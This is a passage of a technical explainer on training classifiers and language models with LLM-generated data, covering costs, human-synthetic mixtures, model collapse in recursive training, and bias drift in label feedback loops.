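Ashok and May state this condition backwards. They write that human annotation is the better buy if the price of a generated example "exceeds 73 times the price of a human generated point". Generated examples are nearly always cheaper than human ones, so this condition would almost never be met. The number doesn't match their own results either, since a ratio of 73 corresponds to 14,600 generated examples. They published the paper at the ACL conference in July 2025, and the text posted online that August still contains the sentence.

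Real prices fall on both sides of the limit. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents for each crowd worker's label in their TikTok study and a tenth of a cent for each label from GPT-5.2. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated the cost of preference data, which records which of two LLM responses is better. At these prices, the WANLI equivalence works out as follows:

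| Prices from | Human example | Generated example | Ratio | 200 human | 17,671 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi, comment labels | $0.083 | $0.0011 | 77 | $17 | $19 |
| Banerjee, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 | $260 | $180 |
| Banerjee, summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 | $260 | $343 |

None of these prices is for a WANLI example, and the WANLI estimates are too uncertain to distinguish ratios of 67 and 77 from the limit of 88. On FEVER, generated data is cheaper at all three prices, since the limit is about 1.2 using the median and 6 using the mean. The calculation covers only the first 200 human examples, and the next 200 would probably add less.

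### Is there a best mixture?

The most detailed experiment on mixing real and generated text for classification is *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*. It uses patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs, in 64 categories that can overlap. Six small open models wrote the generated text, and the classifiers included BERT-for-Patents, an encoder trained on patent text. The paper mainly reports micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories, so common ones dominate. Scores for BERT-for-Patents, in percent, were:

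| Real patents | Micro-F1, real only | Micro-F1, best with generated | Macro-F1, real only | Macro-F1, best with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 12.0 | 70.2 | 2.1 | 47.5 |
| 781 | 23.9 | 76.3 | 2.8 | 54.8 |
| 1,409 | 63.7 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 59.7 |
| 9,566 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 64.6 | 70.2 |

Most of the gain in the first row has little to do with LLMs. Repeating the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one raised micro-F1 to 67.8%, 2.4 points below the result with generated text. Repetition probably helped because the original classifier had barely started learning. Ten passes through 165 patents in batches of 16 give a network only about 110 updates. At 781 patents, randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words, without an LLM, came within a point of training with newly generated patents.

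In the last row, with 9,566 real patents, adding generated data raised macro-F1 by 5.6 points, with larger improvements for rarer categories. The paper calls the gain at this size negligible, which is fair for micro-F1. The table shows the best of more than a dozen setups, which somewhat overstates the benefit of generated data, and there was no repetition control at this size. Still, generated examples may be useful for the rare categories of a dataset that is otherwise large enough.

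With the total size fixed and 165 real patents available, the best mixture was 20% to 30% real text and the rest generated. Training on it gave a score of 70.4%, compared with 67.8% for repeated real patents and 29.0% for generated text alone. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, gained more from mixing, scoring 51.9% with the mixture and 35.4% with repeated real patents, though a numerical problem lowered some of its scores. A larger real share in this experiment meant more copies of the same 165 documents, so these percentages can't be used to decide what proportion of a dataset to collect from people.

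Other experiments had different results. On question answering and story completion, Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell gradually as the generated share of a fixed-size dataset rose, without the sudden drop that Ashok and May report. Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and generated data. They spent $13,000 on preference data for each model, and in the mixtures 95% to 99% of that went to human examples. Models trained on these mixtures almost always scored lower than the model trained on the better source alone, and sometimes lower than both single-source models. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries beat human-approved reference summaries in 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, compared with 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on generated data alone. However, an LLM judged the comparisons, and training a model to write summaries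 is quite different from training a classifier.

The budget seems to matter more than any fixed proportion of real data. *Investigating Cost-Efficiency of LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis* (2024) studied how to find the words in a conversation that refer to an event (triggers) and those that give its details (arguments). At low budgets, a mixture of human and LLM-labelled data performed best, and the smaller the budget, the larger the LLM's share should be. Above $6,400 for triggers and $3,200 for arguments, spending everything on human data was best. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern on helpfulness. Generated data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data was nearly useless at that price, but at $13,000 it overtook generated data for two of the three models.

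These thresholds depend on the generator and will change as generators improve and get cheaper. In the patent experiment with 165 real patents, micro-F1 varied by up to 7 points depending on which of the six small models generated the data. *MisSynth* (2025) reports a similar range for stronger generators on classifying logical fallacies. Macro-F1 was 62.1% with data from OpenAI's o3, 65.3% with GPT-4.1, 69.0% with o4-mini and 70.5% with GPT-5.

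### Classifiers that beat their generator

Pecher and colleagues also compared classifiers with the LLM that wrote their training data, Llama-3 70B from 2024. The comparison matters to anyone who already has an LLM that can do the task and wants something cheaper.

They generated 200 texts per category in 11 languages for three tasks: telling positive from negative texts, sorting sentences into seven topics, and recognising which of ten requests a user was making to a voice assistant. For a fourth task, detecting sarcasm in English, they generated 100 texts per category. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual encoder, on the generated texts, and gave the same texts to three small LLMs, either as examples in the prompt or as data for further training (instruction tuning). They ran everything 20 times with different random samples.

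With as few as 50 generated examples, the small models were on average more accurate than Llama-3 70B, and with all of them they were ahead by about 10 points. The advantage in points over the generator, with Llama 3.1 8B as the small LLM, was:

| Languages | Fine-tuned encoder | Small LLM, examples in prompt | Small LLM, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu, Welsh | 13 | 15 | 18 |
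| English, German | 5–6 | 9 | 11 |

Pecher and colleagues class the first group of languages as low-resource, meaning little text in them is available for training. In English and German, the encoder needed 100 to 150 examples to beat the generator in every run.

Most of the average gain came from recognising requests. On that task, every kind of small model beat Llama-3 70B with as few as ten examples. The lead reached 40 points in low-resource languages and 30 in English and German. On topic classification, the lead was at most 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages, and there was no lead in English and German.

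On sentiment, the fine-tuned encoder never beat the generator. With all 400 examples, it came close in low-resource languages but stayed 5 points behind in English and German. Only instruction tuning consistently did better than Llama-3 70B on this task. Pecher and colleagues plausibly suggest that LLMs see so much sentiment classification in training that there is little left to gain. The task also has only two categories with obvious names, so a prompt without examples omits less information.

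The sarcasm results fit their explanation better than a simple division by language, because the encoder beat the generator by 12 points of macro-F1 even though the texts were in English. Adding more examples, whether generated or human, didn't improve the encoder, though human examples gave a macro-F1 up to 4 points higher than generated ones. For the small LLMs, the choice of examples alone could change macro-F1 by up to 20 points.

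### Failed runs

The averages don't show that some fine-tuning runs on generated data produced classifiers less accurate than random guessing, especially in low-resource languages. Pecher and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting and sensitivity to training settings. Runs on human data failed much less often, though they were also sensitive to the settings.

In some languages, accuracy fell as the number of examples rose from 150 to 200. The texts may not have caused this, because Pecher and colleagues also changed the batch size with the size of the dataset, doubling it from 16 to 32 at 150 examples. An operator who trains only one classifier could get one that fails, so it would be sensible to train several and compare them on real examples.

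### Was the comparison fair?

Llama-3 70B's prompts contained more information for writing texts than for classifying them. Each writing prompt included real examples of the requested category and an explanation of the category that an LLM had written from other real examples. The classification prompts gave only a list of short category names, such as "calendar remove" and "datetime convert". The prompt for recognising requests even described the task as finding the "topic" of the sentence. A classifier trained on the generated texts could therefore learn indirectly from real examples that Llama-3 70B did not have when classifying.

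Llama 3.1 8B, given a few generated examples per category in its prompt but not trained on them, beat the 70B model by 15 points in low-resource languages and 9 in English and German. This suggests that seeing the examples mattered a lot. The 70B model did not see them, and very likely would have improved too if it had.

A fairer test would give Llama-3 70B the same real examples and explanations for both jobs. Training the encoder directly on the real examples from the prompts would be another useful baseline. If there were ten per category, the request-recognition task used 100 real examples, and human and generated data were about equally useful up to that number. Pecher and colleagues say that so few human examples would help less than the full generated dataset. That may well be true, but the comparison with zero-shot classification doesn't show it.

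Even if the accuracy advantage disappeared, the encoder would still save GPU time. An average full run took 15 GPU hours with the generator and 10 minutes with the encoder, including the encoder's training. Instruction tuning, the most accurate method, took 10 hours, so it saved much less time.

### Better than the generator, worse than human data

In Pecher and colleagues' study, encoders trained on generated data were as accurate as those trained on human data up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human data kept improving accuracy, while adding generated data did not. With 400 examples, encoders trained on human data scored up to 10 points higher in low-resource and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points higher in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated texts being less varied and less informative, and note that they did nothing to make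 those texts more diverse.

This is consistent with the finding that classifiers often beat the generator, because the two comparisons have different baselines. Suppose an LLM with a bare prompt gets 70% of requests right, an encoder trained on its texts gets 80%, and an encoder trained on the same number of human examples gets 88%. The encoder trained on generated texts is then 10 points better than the LLM and 8 points worse than the encoder trained on human examples.

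This can happen because writing an example is a different task from classifying one. An LLM may be able to write a typical request to delete a calendar entry, yet confuse real requests with a similar category when given only the category names. An encoder trained on many such texts can learn how the categories differ. But it can't learn about the kinds of request that human data would include and the LLM never wrote.

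Li, Zhu and colleagues found the same order on their humour task. BERT trained on texts that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with real examples in the prompt (few-shot) easily beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's own classifications but did worse than BERT trained on real texts. When the prompt had no examples (zero-shot), BERT scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

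## Why do rare cases vanish when models train on their own output?

A generator used once leaves out some rare kinds of text, and more can disappear in a feedback loop, where each new model trains on data sampled from the previous one. Every sample is finite, so it can miss a rare case by chance, and all later models then learn from data without that case.

### A rare kind of spam in a closed loop

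Suppose 1% of real spam comes from strangers posing as a friend in need. Take the simplest possible generator, which learns how common each kind of spam is and writes new messages in the same proportions, with no other mistakes. Among 200 messages, we would expect two from false friends. But the probability of getting none is

(1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 13%

If one model's output contains no examples of a rare kind of spam, the next model trained on that output gives it a probability of zero. That kind of spam can't return if each model only reproduces what was in its training data and no outside data is added.

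If the type survives, its share has probably changed. One message in a sample of 200 gives it a 0.5% share in the next round, and four messages give it 2%. Increases and decreases balance out on average, so the average share over many separate loops stays at 1%. But a type that reaches zero can't return. False friends are missing from just over half of all loops by the fifth sample and from about 70% by the tenth. Eventually, each loop has a single type of spam, which is the false friend in 1% of loops.

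Larger samples help common types more than rare ones. With 2,000 messages per round instead of 200, a 1% type would almost certainly be in the first sample, but a 0.1% type would be about as likely to be lost as the 1% type was with 200. Adding fresh real data makes losses temporary. If 50 of the 200 messages in each round are new and real, they include a false friend in about two rounds out of five.

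### Shrinking variance

The same thing happens to continuous quantities. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new numbers from it, and refit. Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance by 1% on average with 100 samples, so after 100 rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/100)^100 × original variance ≈ 37% of the original

An estimator that corrects this bias keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the tails still vanish. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance, so random changes that average to zero still shrink the variance in most loops. A few loops with very large variances keep the average from falling. After 100 rounds, the median loop has about 36% of its original variance with the unbiased estimator and 13% with maximum likelihood.

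The best-known paper on the subject, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), proves that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples using unbiased estimators, its variance goes to zero with probability 1. The expected distance from the original distribution also grows without limit, because the center of the curve wanders.

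### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that has little in common with the original and often has much less variance.

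They name three sources of error, mainly finite samples. The second is limited model capacity. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution however much data it has, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. The third is imperfect training, since the learning procedure or its objective can favor the wrong solution even with unlimited data and capacity. The spam generator above has only the finite-sample error and still loses rare types.

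In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then had the model continue each block of 64 tokens with another 64, which produced a generated dataset as large as the original, and used that dataset to fine-tune the next model. They measured perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced it from 115 to 34.

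Later models trained only on generated text lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The wording is ambiguous, but a rise of 20 to 28 points fits the starting perplexity of 34 better than a rise from 20 to 28. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. Those runs also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

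Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Repetition was common but doesn't seem to have caused the collapse, because penalizing it doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so every round removed unlikely text in addition to what was lost through sampling error. But they always took the prompts from the real training text, which limited the collapse. The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it is weak evidence about how fast it would happen in the far larger models of late 2026.

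### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues call the process inevitable, but their proofs assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the internet accumulate instead, and they test what happens when each round's output is added to the earlier data.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch, either on the latest generated stories alone or on those plus all the earlier stories. Error on test stories rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that wasn't the main reason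 it helped, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers trained on purely generated sets as large as the accumulated ones.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in this experiment. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two ways of handling data, but the experiment measures how well models preserve the original dataset, which had probably already lost some of the variety of human writing.

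For linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features, the effect has an exact formula. Let each round have T examples and noise with variance σ². The first model's expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After n rounds, the error is

- n × E₁ if each round replaces the data,
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁ if the data accumulate.

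When data accumulates, round i supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the fitted weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms over all rounds never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each round instead uses only generated data, in growing amounts, the terms shrink only as 1/i and their sum has no limit.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
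|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit on rounds | unbounded | unbounded | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of E₁.*

The formula assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, that T is at least d + 2, and that every round adds the same amount of data with the same amount of noise. The inputs are also real and identical in every round, and the model generates only the numbers to be predicted. This is closer to an LLM repeatedly relabeling the same messages than to an LLM writing new ones. Rare inputs can't disappear from such a loop, so we can't use the bound to judge whether accumulation protects rare kinds of text.

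An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggests that accumulating data gives only partial protection. They trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. When newly generated images replaced the earlier data, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. When the new images were added to the earlier data, error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces generated this way kept major differences such as gender but lost smaller details such as glasses and accessories.

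Accumulation also requires training on more data every round. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which real and generated data accumulated but each model trained on a subset of fixed size, and found that performance got worse gradually. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. In *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, the loops for regression and Gaussian fitting collapse unless the data grow fast enough or stay in the training set.

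### How much generated data does "strong" collapse need?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the bound. In regression on a mixture of real and generated data, even a tiny share of generated data can keep larger training sets from improving performance. The abstract of the 2024 preprint gives 1% as an example of such a share, and the published abstract gives 0.1%.

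Neither number is a threshold. The theorem applies to any share that doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows, provided the generated data are flawed. A simple case shows why. If a share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule, a model fitted to all of them learns a weighted average of the right rule and the wrong one. Its squared error can't fall below about

p² × c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the predictions of the two rules. More data with the same mixture won't lower this floor.

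The floor can be very low, though. With 100 features, and with c² and the noise variance both equal to 1, the ordinary error from having a limited number of examples is roughly 100/n. If 1% of the data is generated, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error is larger than that until the dataset reaches a million examples. If 0.1% is generated, the ordinary error is larger than the floor until the dataset reaches 100 million. If 50% is generated, the floor is 0.25, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 400 examples.

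Some later papers leave out these conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that "even a small proportion of synthetic data" can induce collapse, which readers could easily take to mean that a little generated text ruins a model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result more accurately, stating that collapse can persist as long as the synthetic fraction does not vanish.

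### The same loop under different definitions

The results on accumulation and strong collapse are compatible because the two papers use "collapse" in different senses. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of the term.

In the regression loop with accumulated data, 100 features and 1,000 examples per round, the error rises from 0.11σ² after the first round to 0.17σ² after ten. This loop has collapsed, though mildly, by the definition of Luo and colleagues, who count any decline in performance on held-out data, but not by that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who require the error to grow without limit.

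The loop has also collapsed in the sense used by Dohmatob and colleagues, because ten times as much data has brought no improvement. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of real data would give. Ten thousand real examples would give an error of about 0.01σ². The loop's error is 17 times as large, and this ratio keeps growing with further rounds.

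The results are reversed for the Gaussian loop with maximum likelihood. Its variance goes to zero, which fits Shumailov and colleagues' description of late collapse. But its expected squared distance from the original distribution levels off at twice the original variance, because the center moves less and less as the curve narrows. A definition that counts only unbounded error as collapse would therefore exclude this loop, even though it ends up producing the same number forever.

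With the unbiased estimator, the Gaussian's variance averaged over many loops never changes, even though nearly every loop loses its variance. An operator runs only one loop, so the constant average doesn't mean that loop will keep its variance.

Researchers also disagree about how soon collapse would matter. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers a generator like the one in the spam example and estimates that the number of rounds before only one type is left is proportional to D log N, for D samples per round and N equally common types. The log N can't be right when there are many types, because each message in this loop copies the type of one in the previous sample, and after about 2D rounds on average, all the messages descend from a single original message, however many types there were. Still, with millions of samples per round, either estimate supports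 the paper's view that total collapse poses virtually no present threat.

Rare types disappear long before total collapse. With 200 messages per round, total collapse takes up to about 400 rounds on average, but the false friends have an even chance of being gone by the fifth. An operator who cares about unusual fraud can therefore lose the data that matters within a few rounds.

Accumulation may not prevent this kind of uneven loss in language models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its grade-school math skills. Some already strong skills, such as solving problems about money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra, got worse. The evidence is indirect because an LLM tagged the skills each problem needed, and a statistical model then inferred the skill levels from right and wrong answers.

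### How much human data is enough?

Mixing in real data every round can stop the decline, but reports vary widely on how much is needed. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small proportion of synthetic data significantly degraded performance in some settings, while mixing real and synthetic data avoided collapse completely in others. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and found in one experiment that the learned distribution stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh.

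*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability as both accumulate. The ratio depends heavily on the share of the rarest type. If that share is 1% and the model samples at temperature 1, the guarantee requires more than 20,000 human examples for every generated one. At 0.1%, it requires more than two million.

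The theorem gives a sufficient condition, not the "minimum rate" mentioned in the abstract, so far less human data may be enough. In the paper's equation for the loop at temperature 1, human data pull each type's share towards its true value with strength μ, the ratio of human to generated examples, while training error pushes it away with strength at most η. In the long run, the share therefore stays within η/μ of the true value. If η is 0.001, one human example for every five generated ones keeps a 1% type between 0.5% and 1.5%. The value of η isn't known for real models, so an operator can't use this bound to decide how much data to collect. But the bound suggests that the 20,000 figure comes from the method of proof and isn't a real requirement.

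Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, estimate how many fresh examples each round needs to preserve a rare class over a set number of rounds. In each round, they trained an image generator on 128 examples, some fresh and the rest generated by the previous model, and they added noise to the generated examples between rounds. A run counted as a failure if, after six rounds, the most typical examples of the rare class had less than half their original share. In one test on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare class at 20%, keeping the risk of failure to one in five took somewhere between 72 and 112 fresh examples per round.

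Counting the images labeled as bags would have missed some of the damage. In one case, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had scattered the typical bags and pushed other items into the bag class. If something similar happened with generated spam, the number of messages labeled as fraud could hold steady while the most characteristic frauds disappeared.

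### Models that train on one another's output

Most of this research follows one model and its descendants, but in practice a model may train on text from several others. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from its output. Sources of real data have no incoming arrows. Neither does a model that never updates, which counts as stable even though it may have errors of its own.

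In their theory for linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, collapse depends on where each model's training data originally comes from. A model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to a stable source. But a model can still collapse when only part of its data is stable. In one example, a model learns only from its own output, and a second model learns from both the first model and a stable source. Both collapse, because the first model's errors keep growing and the second keeps learning from them.

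A stable source must therefore reach every model that supplies training data, directly or through other models. By this account, if a final model trains on text from a generator that keeps retraining on its own output, the operator needs to add real messages to the generator's training set, not just the final model's.

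## What do feedback loops do to classifiers?

A classifier can be part of two kinds of feedback loop. In a label loop, the texts are real, but each classifier learns from labels that the previous one assigned, as when a spam filter is retrained every month on messages it has already sorted. In a generator loop, an LLM writes the texts, which then train both the next generator and a classifier. The classifier's training data therefore lacks whatever the generators no longer produce, including the rare kinds of text that disappear when models train on their own output.

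Rare texts don't vanish from a label loop, because new real messages keep arriving. But the correct labels for them can.

### One kind of spam through two rounds

Suppose a spam filter trained on human-labelled messages catches 40% of scams in which a stranger poses as a friend in need. This filter then labels February's messages for the next training set, marking 40% of these scams as spam and 60% as legitimate. If the second filter can't tell the two groups apart, it learns that such a message has a 40% chance of being spam. With the usual threshold of 50%, it lets them all through. When it labels March's messages, it marks all of these scams as legitimate, so the third filter's training set has no examples of them labelled as spam.

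An operator who checks each new filter against the previous filter's labels would see the second filter disagree with the first on 40% of the false friends. From the third filter on, the check would show nothing wrong, because each filter labels all the false friends the same way as the one before it.

The errors grew because the second filter simplified what the first one did. If the first filter had caught only the messages that mention money, the second might have learned exactly that rule and also caught 40%. Errors in a label loop don't grow if each classifier copies the previous one exactly.

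Human labels can prevent the loss. If people correctly label a share h of each month's messages and the filter labels the rest, the share of false friends labelled as spam in February is

h + (1 − h) × 40%

This share exceeds 50% once h is more than one sixth. By March, however, the filter catches no false friends. If each filter trains only on the latest month, the share is then just h, and people would have to label more than half of the messages to bring the category back, far more than preventing the error would have required.

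### Why matching the proportions helps

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a milder label loop that keeps its old data. It starts with a dataset labelled by people. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The inputs always come from the same distribution, so only the labels can drift. To measure the drift, they chose a statistic, such as the share of images labelled "dog", and calculated

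bias amplification = | average with true labels − average with the model's labels |

Their main example is a set of pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate classifier labels every picture "nurse". If its labels go into the next dataset, the share of nurses rises above two thirds. A model that labels a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" keeps the share at two thirds.

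Keeping the proportions stable this way lowers accuracy. Always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while random answers in the right proportions are right only 56% (4/9 + 1/9). An operator could avoid most of this loss by using the most probable label for decisions and storing a randomly drawn one for training. Stable proportions also don't guarantee correct labels, since a filter can mark 13% of messages as spam every month and still mark the wrong ones.

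Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each model's statistic differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the total drift never exceeds

(m + k) / m × δ

A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose the training data have drifted by b, and each model adds another δ in the same direction. The drift stops growing when a new batch has the same average drift as the existing data, which happens when k(b + δ) / (m + k) = b. Then b = kδ/m, and the model's own drift is b + δ, which equals the limit above. The limit is 2δ if models label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label 80%.

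The limit is useful only when δ is small. In one experiment, half the images in the dataset showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by just 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

The other image experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model, trained before any feedback, already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so the limit was above 100% and ruled nothing out. After 16 rounds of feedback, the rate was 97%. Ordinary training had therefore added about 20 points, and feedback added 7.

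The image classifiers always picked the most probable label, yet the dog classifier behaved much like one that draws labels at random. This can happen when a classifier fits its training labels exactly, including inconsistent ones. A new, ambiguous image then tends to get the label of the training image it most resembles, which reproduces the original label proportions. Taori and Hashimoto note that nobody had shown this for language models.

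The paper's only text experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences. When GPT-2 picked words at random from the more probable ones, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the theoretical limit.

### Chains of image models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) also worked with images, and ran both kinds of loop. They used two sets of coloured digits and two of face photographs, and tracked how the models treated a majority and a minority group.

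In the label loops, each classifier learned from images that a fixed generator had produced and the previous classifier had labelled. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On FairFace, a set of face images, it fell from 57% to random guessing within ten generations. The classifiers trained on CelebA, another set of faces, were close to random from the start because the generator misrepresented the original photographs, so that run provides little evidence about feedback.

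Wyllie and colleagues found that each classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when they evaluated it against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. The spam operator above would make the same mistake of treating the predecessor's labels as correct.

The best-known result comes from the generator loop on CelebA, in which each generator trained on the previous one's images and each classifier trained on the latest images, labeled by the previous classifier. The classifiers predicted whether a person had been tagged as attractive. Their accuracy fell by 15%, and the less common gender disappeared from the generated images. However, the classifiers were inaccurate to begin with, and the gender counts came from another classifier.

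Having one fixed, well-trained model label every generation's images lowered accuracy on the digits by another 10 to 20 points. The fixed labeller had learned from the original images and couldn't label the distorted ones reliably, while the chained classifiers adapted as the images changed. But the chained classifiers were considerably less fair. A fixed labeller for generated text could also become less accurate if the text drifts far enough from its training data.

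As a remedy, Wyllie and colleagues rebalanced every training batch with a method called STAR. With two classes and two groups, a batch of 100 should contain 25 examples of each combination. STAR draws 125 images, fills each quota as far as it can, and fills the rest of the batch at random. If a combination makes up 4% of the images, only about five of the 125 belong to it, so STAR can fill only about a fifth of its quota.

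In the label loops, STAR made the classifiers fairer on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace, where the generator produced too few faces from most racial groups. In the generator loops, rebalancing the generator's training data usually worked better than rebalancing the classifier's. But on one digit dataset, rebalancing the generator's data made the classifiers less fair, even though the generated images were more balanced. Replacing half of the generated data with real data slowed the damage considerably.

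A label loop can also cause errors in a practical tool. According to *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, a model that outlines the spinal cord in medical scans underestimated the cord's cross-section after retraining on its own uncorrected outlines. None of this evidence on classifiers comes from LLM-generated text.

### Five rounds of biographies

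The closest test on text is a generator loop in which the same language model writes the training data and does the classifying. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from 2024, and a collection of online biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They trained the model to predict, word by word, the text of 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. This model, trained on human-written text, is round 0.

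In each of the next five rounds, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies and was then trained further on them. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of each text was human. In the few-shot version, the prompt named an occupation and included three human biographies. Both versions used human text in every round, and a loop without it might do worse.

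To test classification, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model held-out human biographies and a choice between the right occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. Guessing would score 50%, so this is much easier than choosing among all 28. They then calculated a gender gap:

gap = √ average over occupations of (recall for men − recall for women)²

Squaring gives large differences most of the weight. If men and women had equal recall in 27 occupations and differed by 50 points in the 28th, the gap would be 9.4 points. In round 0, pastors alone account for about 40% of the sum of squared differences.

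The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing would score 25%. As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model for four more rounds on the same human biographies.

| Measure | Training text | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | Human | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
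| Gender gap | Seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Gender gap | Few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Accuracy | Human | 80.05 | 81.10 | 80.11 | 79.14 | 74.28 | – |
| Accuracy | Seeded | 80.05 | 80.79 | 79.72 | 80.47 | 81.93 | 77.38 |
| Accuracy | Few-shot | 80.05 | 78.76 | 78.87 | 77.84 | 76.53 | 71.66 |
| MMLU | Human | 42.14 | 40.31 | 38.19 | 36.29 | 34.57 | – |
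| MMLU | Seeded | 42.14 | 41.97 | 39.54 | 35.54 | 33.82 | 32.08 |
| MMLU | Few-shot | 42.14 | 40.55 | 38.80 | 29.23 | 26.85 | 24.63 |

With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 by round four while accuracy stayed near 80%, so an operator watching only accuracy would have seen no problem. Differences between men and women were larger than in round 0 in 24 of the 28 occupations, and many of them followed stereotypes. By round five, the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, compared with 9 points in round 0. Since the only other option was "physician", it mislabelled many more male nurses as physicians, much as in Taori and Hashimoto's example.

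With few-shot text, the gender gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and then fell almost to its starting level. By then accuracy had dropped to 71.66% and MMLU to the level of guessing, so the smaller gap was hardly a recovery. A classifier that guesses at random for everyone has no gender gap, which is why the gap is informative only alongside accuracy.

### Does unfairness appear first?

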